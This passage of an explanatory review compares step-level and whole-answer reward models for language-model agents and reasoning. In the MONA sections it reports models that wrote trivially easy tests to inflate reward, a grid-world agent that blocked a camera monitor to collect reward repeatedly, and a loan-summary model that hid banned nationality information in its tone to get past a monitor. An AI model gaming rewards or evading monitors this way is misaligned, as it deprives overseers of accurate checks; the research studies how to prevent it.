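Software projects usually have tests, but an agent can pass them despite working poorly. *AgentLens*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined runs by eight models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs. It classed 10.7% of passing runs on 47 of the tasks as a "lucky pass", meaning that the agent retried blindly, broke things that had worked before, failed to check its changes, or explored, edited and tested in a muddled order. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests, so a pass or a failure on it is uncertain evidence.

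A list of such faults can serve as a rubric. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) applies one to an agent's complete run:

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K

Here q_k, between 0 and 1, measures how well the run meets criterion k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. Suppose the criteria are finding the faulty file (weight 0.4), reproducing the bug (0.3) and testing the repair (0.3). Two runs fail the final tests. The first found the file and reproduced the bug, so it scores 0.7. The second only ran some tests after editing the wrong file, so it scores 0.3. Training on the final result alone would treat them as equal. *ARBOR* (2026) uses reusable rubrics for the same purpose with agents that search for information.

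*SWE-TRACE* scores the run as a whole because its training data consist of comparisons between runs, with no labels for individual steps. The rubric describes the process, but an agent doesn't learn from the score which action was at fault.

*SWE-Shepherd* warns that scoring each action may favour work that is consistent at each step but incomplete. An agent can open relevant files, make tidy edits and run the tests, and still repair only half the bug. The paper found that it is easier to model whether an agent behaves sensibly than whether its repair is right, and its step rewards barely differed between solved and unsolved tasks.

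### Approval before the results are known

Written criteria define what a judge should look for in a step, but developers must also decide whether the step gets credit for what happens later. It does in ordinary reinforcement learning and under the progress rewards that many agent builders use. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue against giving this credit when the final reward is imperfect. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is a version of the process-based supervision that Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed in 2022.

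Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards

Under MONA, it maximises

reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule. The estimate can take into account effects far ahead, but it must be made before the action's results are known. An agent can therefore learn long plans if the overseer approves each step in advance.

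In their coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming exercise and then a program to solve it. A language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. If the exercise were to decide whether a number is prime, an agent could test only numbers that aren't prime and pass those tests with a program that always answers "no".

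| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit to tests, ordinary training | Credit to tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only numbers that aren't prime | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A mixture | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With ordinary training, easy tests earn more credit because they make the second step easier. With MONA, the agent has no reason to prefer them. The experiment's results matched this reasoning over ten repetitions of each method. The model with ordinary training learned to write correct but overly simple tests. It earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same ratings, and neither had a judge that could recognise this strategy.

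The setting was artificial. Gemini was already good at such exercises, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which they believe subtly affected what it learned. The task also had only two steps. They tested longer sequences in a small grid world where an agent earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a block going in, so an agent that obstructs the camera's view can collect the reward more than once. The fully short-sighted agent didn't learn to obstruct the camera, but agents that planned further ahead did.

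MONA can lower an agent's performance, because the agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder until after the game, and an overseer rating moves in advance would probably have discouraged it. In Go, discouraging such a move would only hurt performance, since the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward is flawed, however, a baffling move may be either brilliant or a way to exploit the flaw. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for training the systems of that time, and advised closer monitoring first.

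The method also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. A program that lists the ten test inputs and returns the expected answer for each would still earn full reward. The overseer has to recognise this trick, and Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

### What the user allowed

A step can serve the goal, look sensible in advance and still exceed what the user allowed. Kim and colleagues warn that web agents might submit unauthorised forms, change a user's data or open sensitive information, and recommend permission controls and human oversight. Web-Shepherd's checklist doesn't cover what the user has allowed, because it lists only things to achieve.

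Adding permission as one more item wouldn't be enough. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table on Friday, and the restaurant requires a deposit. The checklist has four subgoals, of which the agent has completed three, and a fifth item forbids payments without approval. Paying the deposit completes the booking but breaks the rule, so it scores 4/5. Stopping to ask the user leaves the booking unfinished but keeps the rule, so it also scores 4/5. If paying completed two subgoals at once, it would win. Permission has to work as a veto:

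score = permitted · checklist score

Here "permitted" is 0 or 1, so paying without approval scores 0 however much it helps. Deciding when "permitted" should be 0 is hard. The user said nothing about a deposit, and some people would be glad that the agent paid it while others would be furious.

Existing systems use rougher signs of danger. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that scores possible actions before carrying any out, and puts off those that might change something permanently. It treats most links as safe and most buttons as potentially destructive, except those with labels such as "back" or "search". After an action, it checks the request the browser sent. A request that only fetches data counts as harmless, while one that sends or deletes data usually counts as destructive. After a destructive request, the agent stops trying to return to earlier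 pages, because they may no longer match the site.

WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, but its checks test whether an action can be undone, not whether the user allowed it. They would classify posting a comment the user asked for as destructive and opening a colleague's private email as safe. Delaying a payment until it seems justified is also different from asking whether the user wants to pay.

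Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows how training can undermine a rule even when a monitor enforces it. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject each applicant from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time, so the model had a strong incentive to break the rule. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

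With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalty but still used nationality, through the tone of its summaries. It said a Welsh teacher who spent nearly all her income had little debt, but warned about the finances of an English teacher with identical figures. Each sentence complied with the rule as the monitor applied it. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as the permitted information allowed.

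The monitor may have mattered less than the choice of what to credit. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still hid the information in its tone. They also replaced advance approval with a kind of rollout label, in which a frozen model made the loan decision from each summary and the summary received the resulting reward. The policy again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though it was trained to optimize only one step ahead.

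## The view that whole answers should be judged instead of steps

Rollouts, retrieved evidence and checklists are all used to score individual steps. Some researchers think scoring steps gains little outside mathematics, and that a judge does better to read the whole answer and give one verdict. A teacher marking a history essay may read every paragraph but give a single grade, so she can forgive a mistake in the second paragraph that the writer corrects in the fifth.

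In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), models judged solutions to mathematics and coding problems better when given the full reasoning than when given only the final answer. The paper calls judging with the full reasoning "process-based" verification, but an outcome reward model (ORM), which scores the whole answer, is usually given the reasoning too.

### Four judges and 14 subjects

The main evidence for this view comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. The researchers, at KAIST in South Korea, Microsoft Research Asia and other institutions, trained four kinds of judge from the same starting models:

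- A discriminative ORM reads a solution and outputs one score.
- A discriminative PRM outputs a score for each step, and the lowest one becomes the score of the solution.
- A generative ORM writes out a check of the solution, then answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the answer is correct.
- A generative PRM writes out a check and marks each step until it finds a mistake. It then answers "Yes" only if every step passed.

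A generative judge's score comes from the probabilities of its final word, averaged over 10 or 16 separately written checks:

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

The generative ORM also examines steps, because it is instructed to verify the solution step by step. But it was trained on checks that only had to reach the right verdict on the whole solution, while the generative PRM was trained on checks that had to agree with the step labels up to the first mistake.

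The judges trained on PRM800K and its human labels for mathematics, and on MMLU-Pro for other subjects. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question and 14 categories, including law, history, health and engineering. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote up to 16 solutions to each of 5,750 training questions, and a model with 70 billion parameters marked the first bad step in each solution. The outcome label only required comparing the chosen letter with the official answer.

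In mathematics, the results agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM chose better solutions than the discriminative ORM. The smaller discriminative ORM, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worse than majority voting. The generative versions of both did better still, and the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM.

Across the 14 subjects, the discriminative PRM lost its advantage. The table shows the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions answered correctly when 14-billion-parameter judges chose among 16 solutions.

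| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative PRM | Generative ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 62.2 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 76.0 |

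The generative ORM scored highest every time, by two to five points, while the two discriminative judges stayed within a point of each other. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM "not competitive", which is too harsh for these figures. It trailed both discriminative judges for all five models when choosing from two or four solutions, but beat them for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B when choosing from 16.

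Lee and colleagues then tested the same judges on exams that the judges had not been trained on. The generative ORM was again the best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MedQA and on LEXam, a collection of law exams, both generative judges did much better than the discriminative ones. On these two exams, the generative ORM beat the generative PRM on SmolLM3's solutions and roughly matched it on Gemma's. Lee and colleagues left out the other three models because those models' answers to the two exams were so poor.

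### Mistakes that accumulate with length

Every additional step gives a PRM another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent. A flawless solution with T steps passes only if the judge accepts all of them, which has a probability of 0.98^T:

| Steps in a flawless solution | Chance that every step passes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 89% |
| 10 | 82% |
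| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

An ORM makes one judgement however long the solution is.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general result. They treat the chance that a solution is correct as a product, in which each factor is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were. The PRM multiplies its own estimates of these factors. If its error is the difference between the logarithms of the two products, then:

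average squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error on a single step. Errors on steps up to k apart may partly cancel, and ρ limits how much. The theorem requires σ² to be larger than 2kρ, so the errors can't cancel completely. If they don't cancel at all and σ is 0.1, the PRM's product is typically off by a factor of at least 1.4 after 10 steps and 2.0 after 50. For a generative PRM, the randomness of its written checks adds to σ². An ORM's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on T.

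The result for ORMs follows almost directly from the assumption that an ORM's random error has the same limit however long the solution is. A critic would dispute that assumption, since a judge reading 50 steps could easily lose track. The result for PRMs assumes that a solution with a correct last step contains no earlier mistakes, which excludes solutions that recover from an error. It also assumes that the PRM multiplies its step scores, but the experiments used the lowest score. Best-of-N compares only solutions to the same question, so an error that lowers all their scores equally does not affect which one is chosen.

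The experiments support the theory in part. When Lee and colleagues sorted MMLU-Pro solutions by length, both PRMs became considerably less accurate than the ORMs on longer solutions. They also compared the 14 subjects, correlating each judge's gain over majority voting with the average number of steps:

| Judge | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
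| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |

With only 14 subjects, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation is that strong. The discriminative PRM shows almost no trend, although the theorem applies to it too.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

A model may write "so x = 7", notice that it dropped a minus sign, and finish with the correct answer, −7. A PRM trained to treat everything after the first mistake as wrong will reject this solution. Lee and colleagues looked for such cases in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step. They found that 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer.

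The PRMs did particularly poorly on these solutions. Increasing the judges' size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned the first-mistake rule more faithfully. To test whether the ORMs had memorised the answers, Lee and colleagues replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, so they had been using the earlier steps.

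The ORMs' advantage here doesn't come from more forgiving labels, because in the mathematical experiments Lee and colleagues labelled a solution correct for the ORM only if all its steps were correct. Lightman and colleagues had already found that outcome labels from a judge of the reasoning work better than labels based only on the final answer, which let through solutions that are right by luck.

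The 15.3% is also hard to interpret because it includes every solution with a wrong step and a right answer, whether the model corrected itself or two mistakes happened to cancel out. A judge used to pick right answers should accept both kinds, but one used to check reasoning should reject the lucky ones, such as the medical solution that relied on an invented blood-test result and still diagnosed the tumour. The test counts such rejections as errors by the PRM.

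### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

Expert step labels are expensive in law or medicine, so models usually supply them, sometimes wrongly. To measure the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. They varied the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each label in those solutions. The discriminative PRM became much less accurate, but the generative PRM lost little accuracy.

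The generative PRM had a different problem, which came from how the researchers selected its training examples. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded those that disagreed with the labels. A check for the generative ORM only had to match on the verdict, while one for the generative PRM had to match on every step up to the first mistake, which becomes less likely as solutions get longer. If a check agrees with each step label 95% of the time, it matches all the labels of a flawless solution 60% of the time when the solution has 10 steps, but only 21% of the time when it has 30.

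On MMLU-Pro, 51% of the checks were kept for the ORM but only 28% for the PRM, and only 13.5% in engineering. The PRM therefore trained mostly on short solutions but was tested on longer ones. Lee and colleagues measured this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps one would have to add to or remove from the training solutions to match the lengths in the test. The distance was 0.5 for the generative ORM and 3.1 for the generative PRM. In subjects with a larger mismatch, the generative PRM tended to improve less on majority voting (a correlation of −0.625).

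Attempts to fix these problems barely helped. A looser filter reduced the mismatch to 2.0 steps but raised the generative PRM's best-of-16 score by only about half a point. When Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced about 60% of the step labels, the generative PRM gained about half a point and the discriminative PRM about one. On these solutions, the generative ORM still led the generative PRM by more than five points. Selection and labelling errors therefore explain little of the gap, unless Gemini's labels were about as poor as the original ones.

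### Step-level credit from final results

All these experiments used judges to choose between finished solutions. The usual argument for step rewards in training is that a single result can't show which steps deserve credit. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* challenges this argument in the case of GRPO, the method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average.

Suppose a policy writes six solutions to a problem, and three of them begin with the same step. One of those three is correct, as are two of the others, so the average result is 0.5. Leaving out a scaling factor, each correct solution gets a credit of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5, and this credit applies to every word in the solution. The shared step therefore receives:

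0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 = 3 · (1/3 − 1/2)

The solutions that begin with this step have an average result of one third. GRPO therefore gives the step the same total credit as if someone had labelled it using rollouts and compared that label with the group's average. The proof covers every shared beginning, provided that training uses each batch of solutions for only one update and weights all tokens equally.

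How much step-level credit this provides depends on how much the solutions overlap. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, solutions shared a beginning in 99.8% of 6,700 groups of six. A single shared opening word is enough to count, so this figure alone is weak evidence of substantial overlap. The share of text that belonged to a common beginning is more informative, and it grew during training. But once a solution diverges from all the others, every later step is credited according to the final result, whether the step was good or bad. The proof restates what GRPO already does and adds no information about those steps.

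The redescription did expose a flaw. In the example, training makes the shared step less likely even though one of the correct solutions uses it, and the effect is three times as strong because three solutions contain the step. The paper's fix is to divide the credit by the number of solutions that share the step. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.4% to 55.8% under one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% under another. A smaller Llama model gained 1.6 points under the first setting and lost 0.2 under the second.

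*VeriGate* (2026) takes the opposite view, that GRPO's outcome rewards are too sparse and don't directly show which steps helped. It adds step scores but gives priority to a check of the final answer, because a learned PRM can be biased or exploited.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, offer a more general argument for learning from results. A shopper with enough receipts can work out the price of each item from the totals, as long as the items appear in different combinations. In the same way, a program can look for step rewards that add up to the known total for each solution, then train a policy as if someone had supplied those rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a policy's performance this way is at most about:

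√(H³ · C · L / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, and L is a term that grows slowly with the number of reward functions considered. C measures coverage and is large if the new policy often takes steps that are rare in the data. They conclude that learning from results needs more data than learning from steps, but only by a factor polynomial in H, such as H² or H³. That can still be a lot more data. By this formula, guaranteeing the same accuracy for solutions twice as long takes eight times as many solutions.

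*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives that a verifier needs about H / ln H times fewer examples with step labels than with whole-answer labels, where H is the number of steps. That is about 6.7 times fewer for a 20-step chain and 21.7 times fewer for a 100-step chain. This is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, because the factor grows no faster than a polynomial in H. The saving matters little when labels are cheap, as with multiple-choice answers, but running seven times as many clinical trials would be infeasible.

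### Tool use learned from final answers

If training on results taught a policy only tricks for one subject, its gains should disappear in other subjects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models only on mathematics, with a Python interpreter as a tool, and then tested them on other subjects. The team, led from the Chinese company Meituan, used this reward:

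reward = result (+1 or −1) + format (+1, 0 or −1)

The format term depends on whether the model calls the tool correctly. Nobody labelled the reasoning steps.

The table compares the trained models with Qwen2.5 models of the same size that had neither tools nor this training. GPQA contains science questions, TheoremQA contains questions that require a theorem, and WebInstruct contains questions from many subjects.

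| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 |
| Trained with tools, 7 billion parameters | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Trained with tools, 32 billion parameters | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored only 52.3% on WebInstruct when it could use tools but lacked this training, so access to the tool doesn't explain the gains. The larger trained model reached about 80% there in business, biology and philosophy as well as in physics, so training without step labels can improve work in other fields. The experiment included no policy trained with step rewards, which might have improved more. The format term also mattered a great deal, since the smaller model scored only 60.2% on WebInstruct without the two-part reward.

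Code can also run without a sound method behind it. In a chemistry example from the paper, the program puts pressures in torr into an equation whose constant normally assumes bar or atmospheres. The code runs, but converting the pressures would reverse the predicted direction of the reaction. Comparing the final answer with an official one could reveal an error, but not that the units caused it.

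### Would better step judges close the gap?

Lee and colleagues tested one way to build step judges. They trained a small set of added parameters without changing the original model, and gave the judges no tools. One 70-billion-parameter model produced all the original step labels outside mathematics. A judge that can open the data or search the medical literature might reject fewer sound steps. But tools can also help judges of whole answers. Med-TIV, which searches medical texts and gives one verdict per solution, beat Med-PRM, which scores each step.

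PRMs also don't have to fail a solution at its first mistake. DataPRM gives half marks for errors that an agent can correct. In *ContextPRM*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) redesigned a PRM for use across subjects by training it on how well each step follows from its context instead of whether the facts of a particular subject are right. Such a PRM needs less specialised knowledge, but it may miss a false claim that follows smoothly from the sentence before it.

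The generative ORM may also lead for a simpler reason, which is that it can work out the answer itself while writing its ten checks of each solution. A fairer test would include the 14-billion-parameter model's own answers to the questions, chosen by majority vote. If these were right as often as the solutions the ORM picks, its judging would be adding little.

The generative ORM was also the slowest judge. It took 0.0571 seconds per solution, over 100 times as long as either discriminative judge (0.0005 seconds). The generative PRM, which stops at the first mistake, took 0.0306 seconds. Generating fewer solutions can make up for some of the extra time, because the generative ORM scored higher when choosing among eight of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions (67.6%) than either discriminative judge did with 16 (64.9%). Lee and colleagues recommend the discriminative PRM for short solutions with clean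 labels when speed is important.

Exam questions also favour whole-answer judges because their official answers already provide exact outcome labels. A legal opinion or a research plan has no official answer, so a person or a model must judge the whole work, which makes the outcome label noisy too. Even with an official answer, rewarding only the result can teach a policy to guess. *PRIME* (2026) compares training on final answers alone with training that also requires sound reasoning, as judged by a 120-billion-parameter model. The extra requirement raised average scores from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter policy and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter policy. This result supports reading the reasoning, which a generative ORM does, but not necessarily scoring each step separately.

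### Finding where an answer went wrong

A developer can't tell from one verdict on a failed run which of an agent's 40 actions to fix. A generative judge could identify the faulty action in its written check. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge can learn to do this without step labels. Their method, TIPS, has a model write its reasoning, mark every step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. Reinforcement learning rewards the model only when that verdict is right.

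Judgments of individual steps improved anyway. On ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none, a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 after training on only 3,200 labelled solutions. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training.

Fan and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory. A judge's written reasoning must contain information about the steps if three conditions hold: the verdict is hard to guess at a glance, the judge usually gets it right, and the correctness of the steps nearly determines the result. Mathematics usually meets the last condition, but agent runs often don't, because an agent can take a wrong action and still succeed, or act sensibly and fail because a website is down. The gains on agent runs were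 correspondingly smaller. The same model found the first error in 49.1% of runs, up from 43.7%.

Finding an error afterwards is also too late if the agent has already paid for the wrong ticket. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a single judge that can assess either steps or whole answers. When the judge chose among nine possible actions at every step, an agent's success rate rose by 7.0 points to 55.7% on TauBench and by 4.5 points to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench, two tests of agents that use tools. When the judge instead chose among finished solutions to software bugs on SWE-bench Lite, the success rate rose by 9.5 points.

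## Whether a step judge trained on mathematics works in other fields

Most public step labels are for mathematics. A developer who needs a judge for legal arguments or computer programs could save a lot of work by reusing a mathematics PRM, if it had learned something general about reasoning. In February 2025, Zeng and colleagues found that mathematics PRMs barely helped in law, history or philosophy. Three months later, Chen, Wang and colleagues found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that a mathematics PRM did about as well on programming problems as one trained on code.

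### Small gains in law, history and philosophy

Zeng and colleagues tested step judges on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam that Lee and colleagues used to compare step judges with judges of whole answers. They took up to 150 questions from each of its 14 subjects and had Llama-3.1-8B write the solutions. For each step judge, they chose answers by a vote among 16 solutions per question, weighting each solution by the lowest score the judge gave any of its steps.

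The table gives the score of a plain majority vote in percent and the points each PRM added to it. Math-Shepherd learned from rollout labels and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from the human labels in PRM800K, so both learned only from mathematics. Zeng and colleagues trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
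| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.34 | +0.87 | +1.68 | +3.16 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 | +4.30 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 | +1.47 |

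With 150 questions, 4.80 points is about seven questions, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gains in philosophy and history amount to less than one. Any step judge may be of little help in history, since even VersaPRM gained only 1.47 points there. In law, however, VersaPRM gained almost eight points, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM achieved 4% of that gain, compared with 74% of VersaPRM's gain in mathematics and 27% in chemistry.

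The VersaPRM abstract reports a gain of 1.3 points in law for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but doesn't state the number of solutions. Its figure for VersaPRM, 7.9, matches the results for 16 solutions, in which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's gain is 0.35 and Math-Shepherd's is 1.31. The abstract therefore probably attributes Math-Shepherd's gain to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by mistake.

The mathematics PRMs did worse when they had to pick a single best solution, failing to beat plain majority voting both in the sciences close to mathematics and in the remaining subjects. The results were similar when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B wrote the solutions.

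### A mathematics judge on programming problems

Chen and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, Peking University and Pennsylvania State University, trained both judges from the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B. For the mathematics judge, they combined PRM800K with the Math-Shepherd data and kept only the steps for which several language models agreed on where the error was. For the code judge, a model wrote reasoning and programs for problems from three public collections, and a language model labelled the steps. Unlike Dai and colleagues' PRM, the code judge therefore did not learn from unit tests.

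Each judge picked the best of eight programs, or the best of four when the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the programs. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ are versions of MBPP and HumanEval with more tests, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks. Scores are in percent.

| Policy | Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | One attempt | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
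| | Majority voting | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| | Mathematics PRM | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| | Code PRM | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | One attempt | 82.9 | 77.0 | 25.8 | 57.5 |
| | Majority voting | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
| | Mathematics PRM | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
| | Code PRM | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | One attempt | 84.8 | 70.9 | 36.1 | 54.3 |
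| | Majority voting | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
| | Mathematics PRM | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| | Code PRM | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

The mathematics PRM beat the code PRM in eight of the 12 comparisons, tied in two and lost in two. Both losses were on MBPP+, by 1.3 points with the smallest policy and 3.4 points with QwQ-32B. Several of its wins were narrow. For example, its 1.8-point lead on HumanEval+ with the smallest policy amounts to three of the 164 exercises.

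The mathematics PRM also helped less with stronger policy models. Its average gain over majority voting was 4.7 points with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2.4 with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 1.1 with QwQ-32B. Majority voting is also a weaker baseline here than on a multiple-choice exam, where all correct answers to a question are the same letter, because two correct programs are rarely identical.

In the AAAI conference version of their paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) still conclude that mathematics PRMs perform comparably to PRMs made for code. Their results support this for their own code PRM but don't show that code labels are unnecessary, because a PRM trained on better code labels might have outperformed the mathematics PRMs.

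### Labels for 14 subjects

Zeng and colleagues tried to fix poor transfer by training on more subjects. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) wrote solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions and a larger one (Llama-3.1-70B) marked the first bad step in each solution. After the researchers removed solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, 84,098 remained. The larger model's instructions included the official answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. The researchers labeled the first bad step negative and every step before it positive, and discarded the later steps.

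By these definitions, a step is bad if it is wrong, hard to verify or off topic, or if it leads to a dead end. A reasonable step counts as good even if it leads in the wrong direction. The labeller found at least one bad step in 47,163 solutions and none in 36,935.

To check the labels, Zeng and colleagues drew 30 questions and, for each, read one solution labelled correct and two labelled faulty. They agreed with 25 of the 30 "correct" labels (83%) and 70% of the 60 "faulty" ones. With only 30 solutions labelled correct, the true rate of agreement for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. They estimated that about 75% of all the solutions had the right label, and put the accuracy of PRM800K's human labels at around 80%.

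They then removed both the official answer and the definitions from the instructions. Agreement fell from 83% to 7% on the solutions labelled correct, and from 70% to 62% on the faulty ones. Because they removed the two together, the test can't show which mattered more. If the official answer mattered more, the method will work only in subjects with an answer key.

VersaPRM's gains seem to come partly from the variety of subjects in its training data, not only from familiarity with the format of MMLU-Pro questions. Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics questions in their data and another on the same amount of data drawn at random from all subjects. The second did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too. Both were trained on the same question format, so familiarity with it can't explain the whole gain.

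VersaPRM started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained on PRM800K. When the researchers started from the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B instead, results got worse in mathematics but stayed about the same in other subjects. The earlier training on mathematics therefore added little in those subjects once the PRM had labels from them.

### Judging a step by the one before it

Zhang and colleagues introduced ContextPRM in September 2025 to judge how well steps follow from their context. It uses the same solutions and starting model as VersaPRM, but GPT-4o-mini relabelled the data with criteria that stress coherence, such as whether a step contradicts the previous one or brings in something irrelevant. ContextPRM also receives only the question, the previous step and the step under review, instead of the whole solution so far.

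The new labels were much stricter. GPT-4o-mini found an error in 25% of the solutions that Llama-3.1-70B had passed. It also placed the first error earlier in 57% of the solutions already known to have one. This comparison doesn't show which labels are more accurate, since both sets came from language models.

ContextPRM improved on majority voting by an average of 6.5 points in the nine subjects furthest from mathematics. In the same test, VersaPRM gained 2.2 points and the mathematics PRMs about 0.5. In mathematics, ContextPRM scored 2.2 points below VersaPRM. The large gain outside mathematics required both the new labels and the shorter input. The labels alone added 0.8 points to VersaPRM's result and the shorter input alone added 1.1, but together they added 4.3.

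Zhang and colleagues also trained separate versions on one subject each and tested them on all subjects:

| Training subject | Average gain over majority voting (points) |
|---|---|
| Psychology | 3.6 |
| Philosophy | 3.4 |
| Health | 2.9 |
| Physics | 1.7 |
| History | 1.2 |

They explain the differences by saying that psychology, philosophy and health rely more on logic, and physics and history more on knowledge. This grouping is odd for health and physics, and the experiment did not measure how much logic each subject requires. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the starting model had already learned from mathematics and gained more from unfamiliar material.

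It is also doubtful that ContextPRM learned coherence rather than correctness, because its labels still count factual errors and miscalculations as bad steps. One of the paper's examples is a question about which vitamin the body needs for beta-oxidation, the process that breaks down fatty acids. The right answer is riboflavin, but the solution includes the false claim that biotin is essential, and its final answer, biotin, follows from that claim. VersaPRM gave the false claim a score of 0.98, and ContextPRM gave it 0.01. The claim is consistent with the step before it, so recognising the error took knowledge of biochemistry. Part of ContextPRM's success may come from stricter labels that taught it to reject such claims.

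### A preference for longer steps

A judge can also reward features unrelated to sound reasoning, such as length. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in mathematical solutions without adding content, either by repeating them or by having the DeepSeek-V3 model rewrite them. In a manual check of 300 rewritten passages, 95.3% had kept their meaning. PRMs still tended to give the longer versions higher scores.

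To correct this, Zheng and colleagues trained a small second model whose output b rises with the length of a step. They combine it with the PRM's score r and the number of tokens ℓ:

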